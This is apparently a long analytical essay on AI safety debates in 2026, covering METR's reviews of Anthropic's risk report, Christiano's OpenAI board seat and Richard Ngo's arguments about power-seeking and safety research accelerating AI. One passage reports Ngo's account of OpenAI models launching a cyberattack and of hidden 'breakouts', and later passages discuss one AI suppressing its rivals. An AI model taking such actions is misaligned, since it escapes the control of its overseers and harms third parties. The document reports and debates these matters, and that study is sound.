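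Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment is low on several grounds, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and its monitoring looked weaker in examples it had withheld from the public than in the published evidence.

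An argument that relies on a model's limits weakens as models improve, and RSPs are supposed to ensure that the next safeguards are ready before the argument fails. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR staff received their employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

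METR had much more access when it looked at automated research the next month. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Campos had predicted this kind of uncertainty about loosely defined limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily settle the question. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

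Two American states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

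These laws partly confirm Christiano's prediction that voluntary policies would help lead to regulation, since lawmakers required a practice that some companies already followed. They also partly support his critics. Each company still writes its own framework, which Brundage had criticized as a weakness, and neither state has set a level of risk at which development must stop. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its RSP voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document.

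### The seat on OpenAI's board

In September 2026 Christiano took a position from which he could directly influence OpenAI's safety decisions. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he joined the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and became a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself, OpenAI Group PBC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported less precisely that he was joining both boards.

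He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, including the company. This is probably the more important post, because the committee can halt a model's release under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025. In 2023 Christiano criticised Anthropic for letting its board approve changes to its RSP without effective independent oversight. His value at OpenAI depends on whether he can provide effective independent oversight from inside.

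Christiano said he wanted to help because AI had advanced very rapidly in the past year while alignment remained a difficult technical problem, which made the committee's work "more important and more challenging than ever". The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate, and said people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. He has also spent years working on the problem the committee has to judge, and has tested frontier models for the US government.

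He remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, since he could otherwise have helped to test OpenAI's competitors, but the center also loses his help with the work he is best known for there.

Ngo wrote that he was "sad and disappointed". He cited the fear he remembered from his own time at OpenAI, and said he had looked for public criticism of the company from Christiano's first period there, when Christiano was writing prolifically, and found none. He thought Christiano had written directly about humanity losing control of AI in his statement on joining, but had expressed only excitement about OpenAI, which Ngo considers one of the main sources of that danger. He thought the timing made it worse because,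 by his account, OpenAI models had launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face a few weeks before, and it had emerged only days earlier that OpenAI had hidden details of previous breakouts from outside investigators.

Ngo expected the appointment mainly to help OpenAI deflect criticism, unless Christiano committed strongly to openness and showed he was willing to be fired for it. Ngo resigned his membership of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations including METR and the Alignment Research Center, because he thought Christiano's views had shaped its strategy more than anyone else's. Ngo still called Christiano a brilliant researcher and a prescient forecaster, and removed an outright condemnation from his draft because he thought OpenAI's executives and capabilities researchers bore more of the blame.

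Christiano's interview that November shows that the seat has not stopped him from warning about AI in general. Ngo had doubted only that Christiano would criticise OpenAI itself. The public may not find out what Christiano says about the company in committee unless he dissents openly or OpenAI holds back a model.

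## Richard Ngo on concentrated and distributed power

Two years before he objected to Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board, Ngo argued that people who worry about AI should be warier of seeking power. He has since extended this argument to who should control AI and how a group can act together without putting anyone in charge.

Ngo worked on alignment at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI's governance team, where he forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. He also designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he defined AGI as AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks because it has the same general intelligence they do. He admitted that this definition was imprecise, since nobody understands in detail how general intelligence works.

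Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024, three weeks after Brundage. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous year had left him less confident that his work there would do good in the long run. Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission* quotes him as saying that he had no single reason for leaving. He thought OpenAI was well on track to make AGI, but had found it much harder than he expected to help make AGI go well.

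### Seeking power, and the backlash

Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), published while he was still at OpenAI, makes three claims about the people who work on AI safety.

Ngo's first claim was that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to shape the values of AI systems. They favour people who share their worries for jobs and grants, recruit students, and try to keep some research and model weights from being released. Ngo was describing the effect of these actions, not accusing anyone of selfishness. Any group that gets things done seeks some power, but he thought the AI safety community did so more than most advocacy groups. Its members tend to judge actions by their results,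 and power helps achieve almost any result. Many also believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and they focus on elites with similar motives.

Ngo's second claim was that the world has strong defences against people who seem to be gaining power. He cited public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of labs for not releasing models, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and AI ethics researchers who ask whose values AI will follow. A movement for faster, open-source AI had also emerged. Good intentions offer little protection from this backlash, because outsiders cannot check them. Ngo thought the suspicion was useful, since people often find arguments for a policy after noticing that it would give them power. He did not want people to put avoiding criticism above everything else, and noted that trying to avoid bad publicity often does more harm than the publicity itself.

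The third claim was that seeking power would become a bigger gamble. Those who took AGI seriously early could invest money and effort that would bring them far more power later. But as others realised that control over AI was worth having, struggles for it would grow and attract people extremely good at winning them. Safety advocates had already helped to found three leading AGI companies.

Ngo recommended work that looks legitimate to outsiders, such as informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power. He also advised caring less about whether decision-makers currently worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because events would eventually make most of them worry, and they would then need to respond sensibly under stress.

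He later added a third piece of advice, which he thought might matter most in practice. People should stop thinking it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well. Someone whose plan has to succeed will want to control anyone who might spoil it. Trying to do so provokes a backlash, which makes the planner more anxious and leads them to seek still more control. Ngo would rather people made contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

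His definition covers a lot of ordinary policy work. In the discussion he said that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking, because they would let safety people decide which models to allow. Brundage's audit plan would probably count by that standard, since some of the people who wrote it work for likely auditors. Ngo thought supporters of such a plan should expect resistance, but he did not think this made the plan wrong.

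The essay originally contained little about the companies building AGI. Ngo added a note that they are also strongly power-seeking, and explained that he had focused on safety advocates because everyone already takes the companies' ambitions into account. At a reader's suggestion, he also disclosed that he worked at OpenAI and that the company had not reviewed the post. He agreed that employees may filter out ideas that could get them into trouble, perhaps without noticing. Ngo now says that fear governed much of what he did at OpenAI, so his choice of subject probably does not fully explain the original omission.

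### What sets off a backlash

One reader pointed out that Harvard and the trading firm Jane Street recruit more elite students than all the groups in Ngo's circle and control more money than the circle's largest funder, yet face far less hostility. The reader thought people object to losing power themselves and to seeing others break norms, not to power-seeking itself.

Ngo replied that Jane Street wants to make money, which is a narrow and ordinary aim for a company. The Gates Foundation mostly chooses projects that nearly everyone approves of, and people still invent conspiracy theories about it. But he accepted that his theory needed more detail about what triggers resistance, and suggested three additions: a broad political agenda, private dealings with many other powerful actors, and unlimited scope to expand. These additions improve the theory because it can now predict which powerful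 groups will meet hostility, though they also bring it closer to what the critic believed.

Another reader asked whether Alice, who wants a job in housing policy, is seeking power when she goes to a networking event. Ngo compared this to asking whether one grain of sand is a heap. In his view, going to one event isn't power-seeking, but pitching herself to the most powerful people she can find at every opportunity is. That seems right, but it leaves many cases in between, and how people classify those will depend on whether they like Alice.

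Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, denied that the AI safety community was a single power base. He said he had tried to get part of it to shut down. Ngo thought outsiders could still reasonably treat it as one, much as people talk about "big tech" even though its companies compete fiercely. He agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in the movement.

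Will Aldred proposed getting better at winning power struggles, while admitting that this would be uncooperative. If Ngo's third claim is right, safety advocates would be competing against people with much more talent for such struggles. But if they stay out, somebody else will win, and the essay does not weigh that drawback.

Lukas Gloor doubted that competence and concern about AI were so separate. He thought people who still dismissed the risk probably lacked some important kind of competence, especially if they worked with the technology. Ngo agreed, but said people who take the risk seriously usually lack a different kind. People need to think first to take very abstract ideas seriously and act first to operate in a complex, fast-moving environment, and few people are naturally good at both.

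### The third wave

Ngo took these worries to a wider audience shortly before the American election of November 2024, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much AI safety work. Ngo (2025) published the transcript the following March as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*.

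Ngo divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, a few people in Oxford and on internet forums worked out the main ideas. In the second, when OpenAI was founded and DeepMind set up its AGI safety team, they tried to act on those ideas. In the third, the movement's actions began to affect the whole world. He dated this wave by events such as the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, the launch of ChatGPT, and the first government summits on AI safety.

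Ngo thought each wave needed an additional kind of ethics. In the first, it was enough to ask which actions would have the best results. Once people ran companies and charities, they also needed firm rules against lying and manipulation, which FTX's leaders lacked. Politics has few clear lines, so people can do great harm without breaking a rule. Ngo concluded that the third wave needs people of good character who do the right things for the right reasons. People who try to shape AI regulation and get it wrong may also leave the world worse off than if they had done nothing, whereas a start-up that fails goes bust.

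He used environmentalism as a cautionary example, saying that environmentalists "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power. He imagined AI safety advocates doing similar damage by restricting open models and so slowing research, hindering useful safety techniques with bureaucracy, or centralising AI so much that it becomes easier for an AI to take over. He said they might also speed up AI, a charge he developed in his 2026 retrospective.

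The example annoyed even readers who agreed with the lesson. Oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change, and environmentalists have also done much to clean up air and water. Ngo conceded that saying "caused" without qualification was sloppy. Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, made a more useful objection, that "be virtuous" is too vague to act on. In Raemon's view, environmentalists had plenty of virtue in general but lacked some particular virtues that mattered. In his talk, Ngo does name one virtue he wanted the movement to keep, a commitment to the truth well beyond what is normal in politics.

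### Anarchy or concentrated power

In the second half of the talk, Ngo explained modern politics in terms of two forces. Technology lets talented people affect far more of the world than they used to, and bureaucracy keeps growing. He thought people who fear the first force tend to see AI risk as a kind of anarchy, while people who fear the second tend to see it as a concentration of power.

| | AI risk as anarchy | AI risk as concentration of power |
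|---|---|---|
| The fear | Small groups can do enormous damage | A few people, companies, governments or AI systems control everyone else |
| Example | Terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon | Whoever controls a country's AI shapes how everyone in it uses AI |
| Remedy | Central control, with regulation of companies and limits on who gets dangerous models | Decentralisation and openness |
| Supporters, as Ngo saw them in 2024 | Democrats and East Coast elites | Republicans and West Coast elites, such as Elon Musk |

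Each remedy makes the other danger worse. A government powerful enough to keep dangerous AI from every terrorist could also abuse that AI, while letting everyone run powerful models would give terrorists access too. Ngo leaned towards distributing power and guessed that most of his audience leaned towards concentrating it. He expected nearly everyone to worry about AI safety as AI improved, so the dispute would increasingly be between two camps that both cared about safety.

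He looked to the US Constitution for a way to reconcile them, because its framers used checks and balances to try to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He thought AI regulation needed something similar, with stronger checks as AI becomes more important. An agency with the power to veto new models would not be enough. The White House's blocking of models on unspecified criteria, which ARI described, illustrates Ngo's worry well, because that power can stop a dangerous model but has no obvious check against misuse.

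Ngo also thought that governments should learn to govern *with* AI. He thought existing tools were so weak that they left people arguing about whether to stop AI. AI systems might make governments more efficient while building in safeguards, or give a neutral opinion in a political dispute. He admitted he did not know what this would look like. One commenter loved the idea of an AI policy adviser but asked who would build it, since its owner could rig it to produce rigorous-looking arguments for any policy, however draconian. An adviser that everyone trusted would be a great concentration of power, so it would need the same checks.

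Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* describes a wider movement towards decentralised AI policy and explains why it will struggle. Companies earn more from AI that works without people than from AI that assists them. In chess, human-computer teams beat computers alone only briefly. Governments will be reluctant to give up control they could never get back, and will ask whether a rival that centralises its AI would overtake them. Leicht thinks decentralisation has a chance only if its supporters can separate AI's civilian uses from its military ones, but suspects the same systems will be best for both.

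### The growth gap and other weak evidence

Ngo told his audience to take his claims about 80% as strongly as he made them. Some deserve a larger discount.

He cited a chart of economic growth in the United States and the European Union as evidence that bureaucracy holds Europe back. American growth had been twice as high over the past 20 years, he said, basically because of regulation. A commenter on *Third wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* read the chart as showing that the American economy grew by 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the European one by 35%. Over the same period the American population grew by about 20% and the European by about 5%. To see how much the American economy would have grown with European population growth, the commenter divided by the first and multiplied by the second:

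1.55 / 1.2 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36

That is growth of 36%, compared with 35% in Europe. Population therefore accounts for about 19 of the 20 percentage points between them. Output per person grew by roughly 29% in both places.

Other readers replied with figures on productivity. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness attributes 72% of the gap in output per person to lower productivity and the rest to shorter working hours. But those figures explain the size of the gap, while Ngo's chart showed how fast the two economies grew. In two data sets, EU productivity is now about 82% of the American level, but the figure for the 1990s is 74% in one and 95% in the other, so the productivity gap has narrowed according to the first and widened according to the second. The commenter corrected an earlier remark about productivity in light of this, but the population calculation still stands.

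Regulation may explain some of what remains. But the commenter noted that Americans who complain about European rules tend to be thinking of Germany, France and their northern neighbours, which are about as productive as the United States. The countries that lag are mostly in southern and eastern Europe.

Ngo's other evidence about bureaucracy has problems too. He showed American government spending at around 50% of the economy, but a reader produced a chart with a very different figure. Ngo said his chart probably included state spending, but that this would not explain the whole difference. He also marked a claim about the number of government employees as incorrect. These problems weaken his account of how bureaucracy came to matter so much. They do less damage to his two pictures of AI risk, a homemade plague and an AI-run dictatorship, because neither depends on what happened to European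 growth.

### The charge of political slant

Several commenters thought the talk was right-wing advocacy. Ngo had promised to pay for essays on what the movement could learn from its mistakes, and David Mathers worried that he would mostly be paying people to agree with him. Ngo called this a fair complaint and said it was roughly why he had not yet announced the prizes.

Mathers also disputed the match between fears and parties. The American left has campaigned for years against the power of large technology companies, and antitrust law exists to break up concentrations of power. Ngo agreed about corporate power, but thought people inside the establishment would find it hard to oppose the growth of state power. Of the people he talked to about AI, government insiders were the most inclined to see the risk as anarchy. He granted that this could change.

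Another commenter suspected that Ngo had adopted the talking points of Donald Trump's movement to win favour with it. Ngo answered, "Occam's razor says that this is because I'm right-wing". He said he had been provocative on purpose because he cared more about changing a few listeners' minds deeply than about shifting the average listener a little. He conceded that attacking environmentalism so strongly in a talk about AI was "probably a bit of an own goal".

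His most important concession was about Musk. Ngo had told the audience that Musk wanted to decentralise control over information by building an AI that seeks the truth. A LessWrong reader pointed to reports that Musk's company, xAI, had instructed its chatbot to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed a new employee. Ngo did not accept this as proof that Musk had ordered it, but he admitted that he should have separated what people campaign for from what they want. He wrote that it would be more accurate to say such people favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves. He thought this slightly too cynical about Musk, who he believed had some sincere attachment to decentralisation that would probably lose out in the end.

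This undermines the last row of the table above. If the leading advocates of decentralisation would abandon it once they were winning, then both sides include people who want to be in charge, and the case for checks that bind everyone is stronger than the case for either side's programme.

### Whether polarisation was avoidable

Ngo hoped that a more cooperative movement would make fewer enemies. A reader who later returned to *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gave it a score of zero. The reader didn't dispute its facts but thought Ngo had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue out of party politics in the United States. The reader argued that Americans have sorted themselves socially into two camps, and that without electoral reform, such as proportional representation, issues become more polarised as they attract attention. Campaigners need attention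 to get laws passed, so on this view they have to accept some polarisation.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of a 2023 paper that proposed regulating frontier AI, made a related point under *Third wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*. Some supporters of open-source AI find licences for AI developers abhorrent and will be angry with anyone who proposes them, however politely. He thought safety advocates were too quick to conclude from other people's anger that they had done something wrong.

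Ngo said in the talk that he did not know how to keep AI safety from becoming as polarised as the two parties. Since then, the parties' positions have shifted more than one would expect from the later critic's theory. The Trump administration, which began by dismissing AI safety, was blocking models by mid-2026, and the leading draft of a federal AI law had sponsors from both parties. The theory may still hold in the long run. But if the parties' positions on AI remain this flexible, it is worth trying to keep them that way, and following Ngo's advice about legitimacy is one of the easier ways to do so.

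### How a group can act without a leader

Ngo has also written about power more abstractly, in a set of slides about centralised and distributed agents. An "agent" here is anything that pursues goals, and it can be made of smaller agents, as a company is made of people. The parts have little autonomy in a centralised agent and a lot in a distributed one. Ngo thinks centralised agents are more efficient and distributed ones more robust, meaning that they cope better with situations nobody predicted. The standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks whatever action has the best expected result, describes only the centralised kind. He would like a theory of "coalitional" agents that are both efficient and robust.

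In the discussion of the slides, Ngo used the example of citizens who all hate their dictator but don't trust one another enough to act together to remove him. They could appoint a leader, but the dictator might then bribe, replace or impersonate the leader. Alternatively, if each citizen valued honesty for its own sake, people would say what they thought of the dictator and believe what others said, so everyone would soon know that everyone else was ready to act.

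Ngo calls this kind of honesty a procedural value because it governs how people behave, whatever they are trying to achieve. People with quite different goals can share it. In some small towns, for example, sellers leave goods beside an unattended cash box and trust strangers to pay.

The computer scientist Wei Dai disagreed. He said that the citizens do not share values, since each would prefer that someone else take the risk. Two AI systems that cared about exactly the same outcomes would have no such conflict and no reason to lie to each other. He also thought that ordinary game theory could explain the cash box, because a thief in a small town risks their reputation for very little gain.

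Ngo replied that distrust can survive even between agents with identical and wholly unselfish goals. Suppose it takes 60 out of 100 citizens to overthrow the dictator, and a smaller revolt fails and brings a crackdown on everybody. All 100 want him gone and none of them cares about personal safety. Each will still stay at home if they expect fewer than 59 others to turn out, because a failed revolt helps no one. If all of them expect this, the dictator stays in power. AI systems that were unsure of each other's goals could have the same problem, since each would rather keep resources than hand them to a system whose goals might differ from its own.

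Ngo said of the cash box that people do not usually calculate the risk of getting caught, because their community has trained them to be honest. He thinks game theory has trouble with this because it derives everything people do from their final goals. Dai granted that such habits might explain a little extra cooperation, but doubted they would matter much when the stakes were very high. This is the harder objection for Ngo to answer, because control over advanced AI would be about the largest stake there is. The slides do not resolve the objection, and Ngo acknowledges that he cannot yet define a distributed agent formally.

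Ngo has continued in this direction, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He now studies how small agents combine into robust larger ones, and how the larger agents then change the values of their parts.

### Whether many powerful AIs could coexist

The slides advise people not to grab resources they don't know how to use, and to support the healthiest and wisest of the many agents that will fill the world. One commenter thought this described how things ought to go and ignored how they would go. The commenter argued that a world with many powerful AI systems would last only until one of them could stop the others from improving, which it would have to do because a rival with different goals might otherwise overtake it. If two or three systems reached that point together, they would cooperate to hold back the rest.

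The argument is strongest if AI systems can improve themselves very quickly, as Christiano now thinks they might, because a small lead could then become decisive within months. If progress is slower, or rivals can copy each other's advances, no system may be able to stop the others without unacceptable losses. Countries of very unequal strength have coexisted for centuries for much the same reason. Ngo's claim that centralised agents are fragile is also relevant, because an AI that had suppressed all its rivals would have nothing left to correct its mistakes. But it could still do a great deal of harm to the people under its rule before it fell.

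Another commenter also expected the period of many competing AI systems to end, and wanted Ngo to admit it. The commenter still thought the period was worth studying, because the rules for what comes next will probably be written during it.

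## Richard Ngo's argument that safety researchers sped up AI

In his 2024 talk, Ngo warned that AI safety advocates might harm their own cause. By August 2026 he thought they had done so on a large scale. His series *What just happened?* is a history of how people who wanted to make AI safe helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic build it faster.

According to Ngo, alignment researchers planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so that people would know how to control very powerful AI before anyone built it. He argues that they instead drove a large share of the decade's progress in capabilities and made little meaningful progress on alignment. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal, though not necessarily the worst possible outcome.

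Ngo blames a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment". Its members justified their work by its expected effect on how AGI would turn out, accepted similar arguments from one another, and almost never spoke up when someone misused them. Such arguments depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. A researcher who wants a particular job can usually find a guess that supports taking it, and colleagues who are afraid to criticise powerful people, or who always assume good faith, will not object. He thinks this is why Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, got the benefit of the doubt for so long.

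Ngo argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to work out consequences on that scale. He still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, and thinks alignment researchers take their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of their size.

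### The evidence from OpenAI

Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing three methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed one. Ngo complains that their engineering work soon had little to do with these proposals. They applied RLHF first to simple agents in toy environments and then to language models, which led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done very little of that work differently.

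Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to scale up the company's first language model, GPT-1, into GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued that alignment research needed stronger models. Amodei said in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Ngo cites. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, that Irving supported the scaling, and that Christiano opposed it internally.

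Ngo's clearest example is WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. He remembers John Schulman, who led the work in 2021, presenting it as an alignment project because a model able to look things up would be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including William Saunders. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously bad. So at least one person saw the flaw at the time and spoke up, which Ngo's picture of a silent community leaves out.

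ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the launch, but expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. That would most likely have been a rival lab where other people worried about alignment were building similar chatbots, perhaps for the same reason.

Much of this is Ngo's recollection or what others have told him, and he has had to correct part of it. He criticised Amodei for not holding back a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size and helped convince academics that AGI was plausible. He withdrew the claim after readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months, and one reported hearing that Amodei had opposed publishing it at all.

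### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind was slow to adopt language models. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought language had limited value without experience of the world, and the few people there who took AGI seriously mostly trained agents in virtual environments. Irving changed this when he arrived from OpenAI, where he had seen models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as an improvement in alignment, and Hassabis later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

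Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. He doubts they were sincere, because alignment researchers at all three companies went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. This inference is weaker than he suggests. A person could reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error and still accept a modest amount of reinforcement learning for a model already trained on human text.

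Ngo looks at how Anthropic used the word "alignment". Its first paper described training a general assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a way to tackle alignment directly. But no such assistant existed, so Anthropic had to build one to align it. By this standard, making a product more useful counts as alignment research. Ngo also thinks that "harmless" often meant politically acceptable. That is a serious complaint about bias, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic sped up AI.

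Ngo expects safety research to speed up AI again, because Anthropic now wants AI to do alignment research, and a model that is good at that will also be good at capabilities research. He gives Anthropic credit for its early work on how neural networks compute their answers, and for not releasing its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT. But he thinks the company ignores how much Amodei's work at OpenAI helped start the race that Anthropic says it must now win.

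### The overhang argument

Many of the people in Ngo's history answered the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that progress now uses up an overhang and so makes later progress less abrupt. Ngo remembers hearing this argument from Altman.

Christiano applied this argument to AI agents and to RLHF. He called agents "dry tinder" if they were weak only because few people had invested in them, since people would invest heavily as soon as agents looked profitable. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more suddenly when they learned what it could do.

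Ngo answers that, on the simplest view of progress, work done earlier lets people do more later. Christiano's own forecast of a gradual takeoff supports this, because in it AI gradually speeds up AI research, so early gains compound. The overhang argument works only if something else will hold progress back later, and Ngo noticed that people who used the argument tended to assume such a constraint without naming it. One person uses the argument to justify speeding up algorithms, another to justify speeding up investment, and others to justify getting visas for AI researchers or starting a European AI project. Each assumes that some other input will stay scarce, but if they all succeed, nothing is left to slow progress down.

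Chip supply was the best candidate for a lasting limit. But AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and much of that money pays for chips and the buildings that house them. Ngo adds that the investment fund Situational Awareness, which shares its name with Aschenbrenner's essays, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. He also points out that several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself very quickly through better software alone. Ngo does not expect this, but if it happens, a chip shortage would not have prevented the sudden jump that the argument was meant to avoid.

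Several commenters thought Ngo had misread the argument. They had always accepted that early progress brings powerful AI closer, and claimed only that it makes the dangerous period last longer. Suppose the final stretch before AI can take over requires experiments that would keep today's chips busy for 12 months. If researchers reach that stretch later, when the world has four times as many chips, the experiments take three months. An early start would give governments and researchers nine more months with systems that are almost dangerous, which may be when they learn the most. This holds even if all the progress comes from software, since AIs doing the research also need chips to run on.

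That is a good reply to Ngo's point about software, but it fails if the early start causes the world to build the extra chips sooner, as ChatGPT plausibly did. One defender of the argument granted that impressive demonstrations could undermine it this way, and said he had not thought through the details. Another commenter expected AI to start improving itself just as investment in hardware was growing fastest, which would make the early start about as badly timed as possible. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, disagreed with Ngo about much else but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

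### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano later defended his work on RLHF in writing. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate examples of good dialogue, a form of supervised learning. If he is right, RLHF did little to cause the boom.

Ngo replies with a result that OpenAI published shortly before ChatGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If RLHF could make up for a roughly 135-fold difference in size, it was more than a minor ingredient.

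The strength of this evidence depends first on how OpenAI had trained the larger model. In its announcement, OpenAI calls it only "a 175B GPT-3 model". Ngo, citing a chart in the paper, adds that it had received supervised training. If so, the test is close to a comparison of RLHF with supervised learning alone, which is what is needed to test Christiano's claim. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the evidence is much weaker, because OpenAI gave InstructGPT supervised training before applying RLHF, and the raters may have been responding to the effects of either.

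Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to produce answers its raters liked and then used raters' preferences to evaluate it. Ngo first wrote that this did not change his point much. When a reader asked why not, he answered that even a much smaller advantage would show that RLHF mattered, but he conceded that the correction could plausibly bring the figure "a long way down".

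The result makes it likely that RLHF improved the product, which is some evidence against Christiano. But even a flawless comparison of which answers people prefer couldn't show how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse chatbot, or how much investors would then have spent.

Ngo's other evidence has similar limits. Hassabis compared Sparrow with "raw" networks, not with networks trained on good dialogues. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had no RLHF, according to Ngo, and it produced some fairly unhinged conversations. That suggests RLHF helps make a chatbot pleasant to use, but Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as having web access.

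When pressed, Ngo said his main claim was that Christiano's reasoning looked suspect. Christiano had helped write the InstructGPT paper but left its result out of his retrospective, and the first version of the retrospective did not mention ChatGPT. If Christiano thought the result was misleading, he could have explained why. This criticism of the retrospective is fair regardless of how RLHF affected ChatGPT.

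It is less clear that Christiano was wrong to work on RLHF in the first place. Marks said he would have done the same, because researchers need to understand a simple method before they can tell whether a complicated one improves on it. Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, a critic of AI companies, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF. Yudkowsky explained that he liked it because the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down under too much pressure and had measured when. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

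### What would have happened otherwise

One reader of the series offered a simpler explanation than self-deception. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and anyone who draws attention to AGI will inspire some people to build it. If no available strategy would have produced more alignment progress relative to capabilities, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

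Others asked what Ngo was comparing the present with. If the whole community had never existed, the world might have less alignment research for any given level of AI. In that case, the community did advance alignment relative to capabilities, even if it sped up both. A more sympathetic commenter proposed comparing the present with nearby alternatives, such as one where the community stayed out of the AI companies. Most of Anthropic's technical staff might then have worked on alignment, instead of a small minority. Ngo agreed with this version, which is easier to defend than his original claim. It is also less damning, because it means the community did less good than it could have, rather than the opposite of what it intended.

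Marks accepted that he should change course if people who made the same kinds of choices as he does had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. Current models could do great damage but mostly don't, they usually reason in words people can read, and they are somewhat useful on tasks with no clear right answer. He thought safety work might deserve part of the credit. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck.

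Neither of them can prove his case, as Ngo admits, because nobody can rerun the decade without alignment researchers. He would like people to treat hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise have happened as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising an employer. A commenter objected that this would rule out too many plausible ways of doing good. The rule would also count against Ngo's own argument, because his claim that safety researchers sped up AI implies that it would have come more slowly without them. One critic thought that they had brought it forward by two to four years at most.

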